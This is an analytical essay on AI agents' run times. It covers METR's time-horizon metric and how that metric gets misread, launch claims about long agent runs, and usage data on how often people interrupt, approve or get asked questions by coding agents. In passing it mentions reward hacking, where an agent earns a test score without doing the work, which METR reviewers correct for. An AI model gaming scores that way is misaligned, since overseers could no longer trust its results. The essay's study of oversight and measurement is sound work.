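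Prompting agents to continue can lengthen a run indefinitely without producing further progress. Zhang and colleagues gave an existing multi-agent system, CORAL, a budget of one billion tokens to speed up a program for graphics chips. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens. The system kept running, but the agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal despite restarts and prompts to continue, and 98% of the final 1,500 sessions made no tool calls.

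### When more hours bring better results

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, made the strongest version of the opposite claim about its model GLM-5.1. Its project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, claims, "The longer it runs, the better the result". The evidence is a run in which the model had to maximize the number of queries per second that a vector database (a system that finds similar items in a large collection) could answer without losing accuracy. The model started from a skeleton program and could edit, compile, test and profile the code.

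The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* reports that the best earlier score was 3,547 queries a second, set by Claude Opus 4.6 in a standard test of 50 rounds. GLM-5.1, with no limit on rounds, reached 21,500 after more than 600 rounds and 6,000 tool calls. Around round 90, it switched from searching all the data to grouping similar items and searching only the likely groups. Around round 240, it added a rough sorting stage before the precise one. Z.ai counts six such changes of strategy. VentureBeat's *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?* calls the result a staircase pattern, with small adjustments between large jumps.

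Both of those changes came after the standard test would have ended, so the extra rounds mattered. The sixfold gain over Opus 4.6 is not a fair comparison of the models, because only GLM-5.1 had the extra rounds. On a different test, which involved speeding up code for graphics chips, Opus 4.6 achieved a 4.2-fold gain and GLM-5.1 a 3.6-fold gain. All these results came from Z.ai's own tests, and *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks* notes that the company did not explain how it had optimised the model for long tasks.

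Like the programs that Kimi K2.6 sped up, the database suited an unattended agent because every round produced a numeric result. Z.ai also had GLM-5.1 spend eight hours building a Linux-style desktop in a web browser, reviewing its own work and choosing what to add next. That run produced a file browser, a terminal and games, but no measure of whether the desktop was better after eight hours than after four. According to The Decoder, Z.ai says reliable self-assessment on tasks without clear metrics still needs work.

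In broader studies, more time usually helps, but each extra hour adds less. *EdgeBench* ran five models for 12 hours on 134 tasks, and Opus 4.8 led throughout. Its average score was 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve, so the first two hours produced three-quarters of the final score and the last two added 0.4 points. The averages closely follow the curve *S(t) = S*<sub>max</sub> */ (1 + (t*<sub>mid</sub>*/t)*<sup>β</sup>*)*, where *S*<sub>max</sub> is the score the agent approaches over time, *t*<sub>mid</sub> is the time it takes to reach half that score and β sets how steeply the score rises.

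A rising best score might reflect only more tries at the same problem. To check, *EdgeBench* compared one continuous 12-hour run by Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs on 17 tasks. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the best of the six scored 36.1, so the agent was using what it had learned earlier in the run.

That advantage does not last indefinitely. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) compared long sessions with repeated fresh attempts using Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results against one another. If one side makes *n* independent attempts and the other makes *m* of the same quality, each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the first side has the best one are *n* to *m*. In Elo terms that is a lead of 400 log<sub>10</sub>(*n/m*), or 400 points for ten times as many attempts. A session that gains fewer than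 400 points from ten times as many tokens is therefore doing worse than using those tokens to make fresh attempts.

The four agents they tested often beat that rate early on but then slowed, and at the largest budgets all four were below it. On one packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points. This fits with *EdgeBench*, since very short sessions lose useful experience and very long ones get stuck. In a programming contest that Liu and colleagues also studied, the agents levelled off within a day, while the ten best human entrants kept improving for days and overtook them.

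Agents are poor at noticing when their progress has levelled off. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that had most of its proposals accepted in a stretch of seven, then made 29 more, few of which helped, without recognising the change. Outside control can prevent some of this waste. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) tested a rule that stops a run when further progress looks unlikely, and found that it could save half the time and keep about 90% of the final score.

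Software can also get worse as an agent adds to it. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents extend their own programs to meet a series of new requirements. In 77% of cases, complexity became more concentrated in a few already complicated functions, which makes code harder to change. Instructions to write clean code improved the initial code but did not slow the decline. Each requirement began a new session, so the decline came from the agents' earlier design choices rather than from an overlong session history. A person who reviewed the design early might have prevented some of the damage.

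### The case for run time as evidence

Long runs became possible because agents improved. Early agents lost track of the task within minutes, and no harness could have got a week of useful work out of them. Carlini gave the compiler project to successive Claude models, a rare case of the same task being tried across generations. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. A model that can use two weeks of machine time has an ability that its predecessors lacked, and short tests would have missed it. In the three-hour tests by Li and colleagues, 42% of successes came after the first hour.

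In those cases, however, the evidence is the work, and the hours matter only because the work took that long. Li and colleagues recorded 800 runs that used the full three hours and failed. Successful runs can end early, so on a fixed set of tasks the longest runs are mostly failures. The third hour accounted for 51% of the spending but 21% of the successes. GPT-6 Astra solved 34 of its 36 successful tasks within the first hour.

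The companies' launch claims describe selected successes, with no failure rate or common task. Progress over a fixed time would be a better headline measure, because it rises as agents get faster, whereas run time may fall. *EdgeBench* found that how much frontier agents improve in two hours, from similar starting points, has doubled about every three months.

### What a report of a long run would need to state

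Six pieces of information would let a reader interpret the length of a run. Carlini's post includes more of them than most company announcements.

| Item | Why the hours depend on it | What Carlini disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Task, with human task length | A long run can mean a large job or a slow agent | A compiler able to build Linux, with no estimate of human hours |
| Settings | Model speed, number of agents, permissions and stopping rules all change the clock time | The model, 16 agents, the loop's code and permission prompts off |
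| Human inputs | Guidance and new tests can rescue a stalled run | The main changes, with no count or times |
| Attempts | A single success may follow many failures | Results from earlier models, but no count for Opus 4.6 |
| Cost | Parallel agents can hide a great deal of work in a short time | Just under $20,000 for the model, with no figure for Carlini's time |
| Quality of the result | An agent can run for hours and produce nothing useful | Test results, known faults and public code |

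The number of attempts is the easiest detail to leave out of a report on a long run. Suppose an agent finishes a certain 30-hour job one time in ten. A company that tries 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. After one success, it can truthfully announce that its agent worked for 30 hours and finished the job, even though a customer who tries the job once has a 90% chance of failure.

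## What does METR's time horizon measure, and why is it read as run time?

Companies that announce long runs don't use a common set of tasks or report how many attempts they made, and they usually don't measure how big the job was. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, does all three for its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which an agent has an even chance of success, according to a curve fitted to the agent's test results. The figure is easy to mistake for a run time because it is given in minutes and hours, and METR measures it on agents that work without help.

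### Tasks, people and agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The 66 shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The last seven are machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours. A program scores every task.

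To find the human task lengths, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to make timed attempts at the tasks. The study used more than 800 of these attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

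Two features of this procedure affect what an "hour" means. People succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and METR leaves the failures out when it calculates a task's length. People also started each task without prior context, which METR compares to the position of a new hire or a freelancer. On some repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, a one-hour task could take someone who knows the software three to 12 minutes.

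The agents get the same instructions as the people. METR puts each model in a harness and lets it work up to a limit on tokens and time. In the 2025 study, METR ran each agent about eight times on each task, and it now does six runs. Each run counts as a success or a failure, so for tasks with a graded score, METR sets a pass mark meant to represent human performance. Reviewers then look for reward hacking, in which an agent earns the score without doing the work, and correct the results.

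### From success rates to one number

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to this decline for each agent, using logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which counts task length in doublings, the curve amounts to

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β (log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*)

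Here *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the human task length. The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The fitting procedure chooses the *h* and β that best match the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The log-odds fall by the slope β each time the task length doubles.

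An agent with a horizon of five hours and an illustrative slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about one hour. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 doublings shorter than five hours. Since 2 to the power 2.31 is about 5, the task has to be about a fifth as long, which is one hour. The same curve gives the agent's chances of success on tasks of other lengths.

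| Human task length | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2.5 hours | 65% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 35% |
| 20 hours | 23% |
| 40 hours | 14% |

The agent's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at five hours. It still has about a one-in-seven chance of completing a job that would take a person a working week, and it fails a fifth of the jobs that would take a person an hour. The slope in this example is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Extending the curve to 99% reliability would give a horizon of about a minute and a half. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take far more tasks, with almost no errors in them.

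The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that gives an agent the same kind of job every day may therefore see it succeed nearly always or hardly ever.

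### The trend, and where the measurements stand

In the original study, Kwa and colleagues calculated that the time horizon of leading models had doubled every 207 days, or about every seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025.

METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite in January 2026, with 228 tasks. The number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. On the new suite, GPT-5's time horizon, for example, rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The horizon's long-run doubling time stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models had not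 changed, so most of these changes came from the choice of tasks, and METR advised treating the new suite as measuring a slightly different quantity.

Models soon became too capable for the new suite as well. In March 2026, Cotra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally. METR needs plenty of tasks that an agent fails in order to estimate the length at which it fails half the time, and by then few remained. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". Nguyen and Fithian treat that model as the end of the series.

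METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people much longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR estimated the human times for the longer tasks, so the top of the new chart depends even more on estimates than the top of the old one did.

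### METR's own corrections

Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's original study, describes the time horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. On its website, METR answers "No" to the question of whether the horizon is how long agents can act autonomously. Kwa put the same correction first in a note that METR published in January 2026.

METR measures the length of a task in serial work. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. An agent could therefore work through the problems for weeks without having a time horizon of more than an hour. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem and a person has to remember what they have already tried.

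Kwa also warned against reading the numbers too precisely. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little point in caring whether one model was 10% or 20% ahead of another. Suite 1.1 narrowed the interval later that month to between just under three hours and just over 12.

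A manager can't use the horizon to decide what to delegate. Some jobs are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are costly or hard to spot. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon won't halve the human work. An agent might need half as many interventions, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Longer uninterrupted runs likewise save less labour than they appear to if each intervention takes more work.

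For anyone interested in check-ins, the most important limitation Kwa acknowledges in the note is that METR has "no tasks involving multi-turn interaction with a human". Most human jobs that last for months involve working with others. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. Without tasks that involve such feedback, the question has no right answer. The horizon therefore can't show how much guidance an agent would need on a long project, or whether it would ask for guidance at the right time.

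The design of the tasks also removes most reasons for an agent to ask questions. The tasks are self-contained and well specified, and when METR revised the suite, it generally changed or dropped tasks because they had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy shortcuts. This makes the suite a fairer test of whether an agent can do the work, but it also takes out confusing instructions that a good employee would often raise with a manager. A test designer would normally fix a gap like the one about closed accounts in the earlier example before assigning the task.

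### How human time became hours of autonomy

Some of the confusion begins with METR's wording. A caption in the 2025 study refers to the length of tasks that "generalist autonomous frontier model agents" can complete, and to future agents that "independently complete" work that takes people days or weeks. The January 2026 release describes the horizon as a way of measuring "autonomous capabilities". This wording is accurate, since the agents have no help during the test. But a statement about the time horizon, such as "can complete a five-hour task autonomously", is very close to "can work autonomously for five hours", which the horizon does not measure.

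The qualification is also easy to lose in a summary. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), a commentary on METR's results, introduces them as a trend in "the duration of the tasks that frontier AI agents can solve", and explains a little later that the durations are how long the tasks take humans. If a summary repeats only the first statement, readers can't tell whether the time is the human's or the agent's.

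The blog *AGI Progress Journal* took METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, 14.5 hours, as a sign that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in "sustained agent autonomy". It compared this with GPT-5.2's horizon of 394 minutes and calculated from the 56 days between the two models that horizons were doubling every 49 days. On 3 March, METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting, which probably explains why Cotra gave a figure of about 12 hours two days later. The interval Cotra reported included GPT-5.2's figure, so the difference between the models could have been much smaller than the blog assumed.

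The link to METR is harder to establish in news reports. Goldman's January 2026 article in *Fortune* describes a progression from seconds to minutes to hours that resembles METR's chart, except that METR measures tasks by how long they take humans. Goldman may have had the chart in mind or may have been describing the experience of using the products.

*MIT Technology Review* devoted an article to the misreading in February 2026. In November, according to Newsroom America, the magazine again said that people had often misinterpreted the plot, and it blamed the complexity of the plot's measures. Nobody has measured how common the mistake is, but METR and Kwa both thought it common enough to correct first, which is the best evidence that it is widespread.

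OpenAI's publications use both human task length and agent run time, but keep them separate. In September 2026, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Those few days are a human task length. The company also reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that this figure is agent run time divided into eight-hour days. It comes to about 25 hours of run time for each human workday, which a researcher could reach by running three agents for a little over eight hours each.

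A summary of Kahn's (2026) *Fortune* article, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, treated this run time as human labour, reporting that agents "now do three days work for every one its human researchers do". Three days of running might have produced a month's worth of human work or none. Readers of METR's chart make the opposite mistake when they take human time for machine time.

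METR's time horizons can differ widely from the run times in the first company announcements. The horizons below come from METR's original suite, which covered all three models.

| Model | Advertised run time | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 hours | 1 hour 26 minutes | 44 minutes to 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 30 hours | 2 hours 2 minutes | 59 minutes to 4 hours 12 minutes |
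| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | More than 24 hours | 2 hours 53 minutes | 1 hour 21 minutes to 6 hours 51 minutes |

Every advertised run is longer than the upper bound of the model's confidence interval for its time horizon. The figures don't contradict each other, because a model can keep running for as long as its harness allows. Someone who mistook the horizon for a limit on run time would conclude that Anthropic had exaggerated Sonnet 4.5's endurance by a factor of 15.

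The horizon casts some doubt on what the long runs achieved. Since agents usually work faster than people, 30 hours of steady progress should amount to well over 30 hours of human work. With the illustrative slope of 0.6, Sonnet 4.5 would have about a 9% chance of completing even a 30-hour human task. Without a named task, readers cannot tell whether the job consisted of many smaller pieces, or whether the run was slow, unsuccessful or a rare success.

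Readers can reasonably treat the horizon as a rough sign of independence, because an agent that can complete larger jobs can usually get further before someone has to intervene. Horizons and run times also rose quickly over the same period, and Anthropic itself compares METR's figures with how long agents run in ordinary use. But five hours on METR's chart does not mean that an agent can run for five hours without anyone needing to check on it.

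### Is the horizon a good headline?

Critics of the chart mostly accept that agents are improving quickly. They question how much one can conclude from a single number of hours, and METR agrees with many of their objections.

The human times are one weak point. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the task lengths in suite 1.1 come from expert judgement rather than timed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such uncertainty matters. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

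This supports Kwa's earlier defence that if all the tasks are twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the trend stays the same. The defence fails if the error grows with task length, which it might, since METR has mostly not timed the longer tasks. Kwa reports that a colleague, Tom Cunningham, raised this possibility about the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler couldn't test the related possibility that METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks.

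A doubling of the time horizon also represents more progress in some parts of the scale than in others. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship, they found that difficulty hardly changed between two minutes and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Kwa had recommended a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to support it. METR kept the simple one partly so that people could understand the method.

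A time horizon also applies only to a particular kind of work. In a follow-up study, METR found similar horizons for mathematics but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa puts Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Success can vary widely even within one company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the company's models. METR addresses this by stating the domain on its page, but headlines usually omit it.

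Automatic scoring makes large tests practical, but *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* points out that it also selects the kind of task on which reinforcement learning works best. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, so a task that can be scored automatically can also be used for training. Kwa agrees, and says that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the ones AI companies build for training, which Kwa calls hard. Automatic scoring would also make it easy for a developer to target the time horizon to get a better score.

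Naam (2026) made the harshest criticism in November 2026, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compared an extrapolation of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal work. The extrapolation put the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. The central estimates from the companies' figures were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, so the extrapolated horizon was 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's.

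The comparison is less damaging to METR than it looks. The 26.7 hours came from converting scores on a separate index of AI capabilities, and METR had said in May that its suite couldn't support measurements above 16 hours. The result also depends on the choice of an 80% success threshold. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to the company's September report, showed agents completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That would put the 50% horizon near two hours, so a headline could give either 12 minutes or two hours for much the same performance. Naam is still right that a forecast built on METR's chart should not assume that real work looks like the test.

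METR had found the same weakness in 2025. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", which covers features such as limited resources and an environment that changes during the work. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but performance improved at a similar rate on both kinds. The November update includes tasks that have no automatic score. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. However, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached a standard METR calls "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models had been "clearly below" it. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

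## How long do agents run in ordinary use, and how often do they ask?

In records of everyday use, a typical stretch of an agent's work lasts a minute or less. In these settings the user can interrupt and the agent can ask questions, whereas METR tests agents on clear tasks with nobody to consult, and company announcements describe runs that went well.

The most detailed account is a study of agent use that Anthropic published in February 2026. The company had whole Claude Code sessions, so it could time each turn and see what ended it. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. The API sample covers a much wider range of uses, but Anthropic can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into a session, so it can't use the sample to measure how long an agent ran. Because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading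 the conversations, Claude classified them, judging how complex each task was, whether a person was involved and why work stopped.

### How long turns last

The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, and it had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the preceding months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic put this figure first in its list of findings.

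The figure then fell somewhat from mid-January. The number of users doubled by mid-February, which Anthropic suggested had changed the mix of sessions. It also suggested that people returning from the holidays had switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks. Latent Space's newsletter commentary *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, which presented the study as Anthropic's own version of METR's data, noted a rebound after Opus 4.6 was released.

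Anthropic focused on the longest turns because they show the most ambitious uses, but they are poor evidence of how most people work. The longest one in a thousand turns can come from a small group of users, so the figure can change when that group changes, even if the agent doesn't. Anthropic gives this kind of explanation for the January fall. It also concedes that turn length is an imperfect proxy for autonomy.

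Two later datasets cover the same product. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analysed Claude Code records from companies in spring 2026. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions that open-source developers had agreed to publish. Its September release holds almost 18,000 sessions with several coding agents, but turn lengths were calculated only for Claude Code.

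| Users | Period | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interactive users of Claude Code | October 2025 to January 2026 | About 45 seconds | Under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
| Companies | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Open-source developers | January to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

All three show that most turns are very short and that a few last the better part of an hour or longer. The differences between the rows don't show a trend, because the users and methods differ. Jellyfish counts in whole minutes and gives every turn at least one, so its median is the lowest possible. A question ends a turn in Anthropic's count, but Baumann and colleagues don't end a turn when Claude asks the user a question through its built-in tool. In their data, the median hardly changed during 2026 and the length of the longest turns fluctuated.

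The longest turns in Jellyfish's data also include a good deal of waiting. In a small sample of them, Jellyfish Research found that one agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another resumed every 10 minutes to run a scheduled check that produced no output.

In Jellyfish's data, the longest 0.1% of turns produced about 20 times as many commits as turns below the 90th percentile. Its percentiles imply that those turns were more than 20 times as long on average, so they produced fewer commits per minute, yet Jellyfish concluded that long-running agents are more productive. Jellyfish also repeats the misreading of METR's chart, predicting from it that agents will "run for as long as 4 hours" by the end of 2026.

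The two companies report different effects from new models. Anthropic saw the longest turns lengthen smoothly across releases. In Jellyfish's data, they jumped above 150 minutes soon after Opus 4.7 came out, then settled near 90 minutes, within the range that Opus 4.6 had already reached. The first people to try a new model probably give it unusually large jobs, which could explain the spike.

OpenAI's figures are daily totals. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) added up the time each user's Codex agents were active, leaving out gaps of more than 30 minutes. On 11 June 2026, the median for OpenAI employees was 2.5 hours, which could be a single long run or 200 turns of 45 seconds. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. Totals were much lower outside the company, where about two-thirds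 of users never had two agents running at once during the week studied.

According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), 70.2% of a sample of individual Codex users made at least one request in May that would have taken a person more than an hour, and 25.6% made one that would have taken more than eight. A model estimated these human task lengths, and OpenAI calls them directional rather than exact. A user needed only one such request to count, so most requests may still have been small.

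Anthropic's turn lengths and OpenAI's daily totals both leave out agents that a script starts with no person present. Carlini's compiler agents ran this way, in a scripted loop, and some of the longest runs in company announcements may have too. The usage data therefore can't show how common week-long runs are, only that they are far from the normal experience of a person working with an agent.

### How people supervise

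Users give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved all actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how users oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action and can refuse one before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company takes this as a reason not to require approval of every action. It also says that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that some of the rise in auto-approval may only reflect people finding the setting,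 since manual approval was the default at the time.

The 91% of turns without an interruption may have gone well, or the user may not have been watching. Users also interrupted for different reasons. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had already received enough help to continue alone, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. A falling interruption rate could therefore reflect a faster product as well as a more reliable one.

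The API data suggest that people supervise harder work less. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Across all tasks the figure was 73%, and Anthropic judged only 0.8% of actions irreversible. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications and found that they sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true levels of involvement are probably lower.

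Jellyfish reports a steeper decline, but much of it follows from how it defines supervision. It measures the share of a turn's time in which a person is active, and calls 30% or less "low". Only 9% of turns below the 90th percentile had low supervision, compared with 83% of the longest turns. One minute spent typing instructions is half of a two-minute turn, which would count as medium supervision, but only about 1% of a 94-minute turn, which would count as low.

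In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Later that month, auto mode became the default on most paid plans. The February figures therefore describe the product when manual approval was the default, but users on those plans now have to opt into it.

Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern among open-source developers. Claude's request to begin work after planning accounted for only 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted.

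Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) helps explain the difference. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

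A typical session in that study had about four turns, and each prompt led to about 10 actions. Users whom the model rated as novices at the task got about five actions from a prompt, and experts got 12. Most of this gap probably comes from differences other than expertise. After Anthropic accounted for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation, the model family and the month, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with 9% more actions, or about 40% more from bottom to top. Part of an agent's apparent independence still seems to come from the person giving the instructions.

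### When the agent asks

Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Claude also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became harder. The company took this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but added that Claude might be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode might affect the count.

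Claude sorted the stops by cause. The most common were these:

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Better access would reduce the need for 33% of these stops, because the agent could run the tests itself and would already have the right credentials. Its turns would get longer, and its user would lose little say in the work. Another 59% of the stops are choices, clarifications and approvals, which concern what the user wants. Removing those would lengthen turns by the same amount, but the agent would be guessing or acting without consent.

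The first finding in Anthropic's study is that Claude works for longer before stopping, and the study counts a question as a stop. Anthropic later describes stops that the agent initiates as "an important kind of oversight" and urges other developers to train models to recognise their uncertainty and raise it. Following this advice could lower the measure used in the first finding. If an update led Claude to ask one useful question halfway through a 50-minute job, the job would count as two 25-minute turns. The turn length would drop from above the January record to about the level of the previous October.

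The two positions are compatible, since an agent could ask more questions and still have longer turns if its jobs grew fast enough. Anthropic never claims that longer turns are better, but it describes Claude as limiting its own autonomy when it asks, and acknowledges only in a footnote that stopping to ask is itself a form of agency. Reporting turn lengths by what ended each turn would show whether the longest turns grew because Claude was finishing bigger jobs or because it was asking less.

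Outside data from Baumann and colleagues cast doubt on Anthropic's finding that Claude asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Claude Code asked in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it was writing, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. The rates stayed fairly stable from January to September.

Some of the difference may come from how questions were counted. *SWE-chat* appears to count uses of Claude's question tool, so it could miss questions that Claude writes as ordinary text at the end of a reply. Anthropic had Claude read the sessions, so its count could include those questions, but Claude could also mistake a polite closing offer for a request. The populations also differ, since *SWE-chat* covers early adopters who volunteered their records, and about 16% of its sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool. It is therefore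 unclear whether Claude asks more often than people interrupt.

Interruptions are only a small part of how people correct agents. In *SWE-chat*, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. The exact rate is uncertain, because a small language model identified the pushback, and its judgments of whether a user had pushed back matched human labels 79% of the time. But it is far higher than the rate of interruptions or questions. Most of these corrections come after the agent has stopped, so they can't shorten the turn.

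Baumann and colleagues conclude that agents "may be gaining autonomy faster than they are learning when to seek guidance". The rates alone can't establish this, because a correction doesn't prove that a question would have helped. The user may be correcting a plain bug, or may have decided they want something else after seeing the result.

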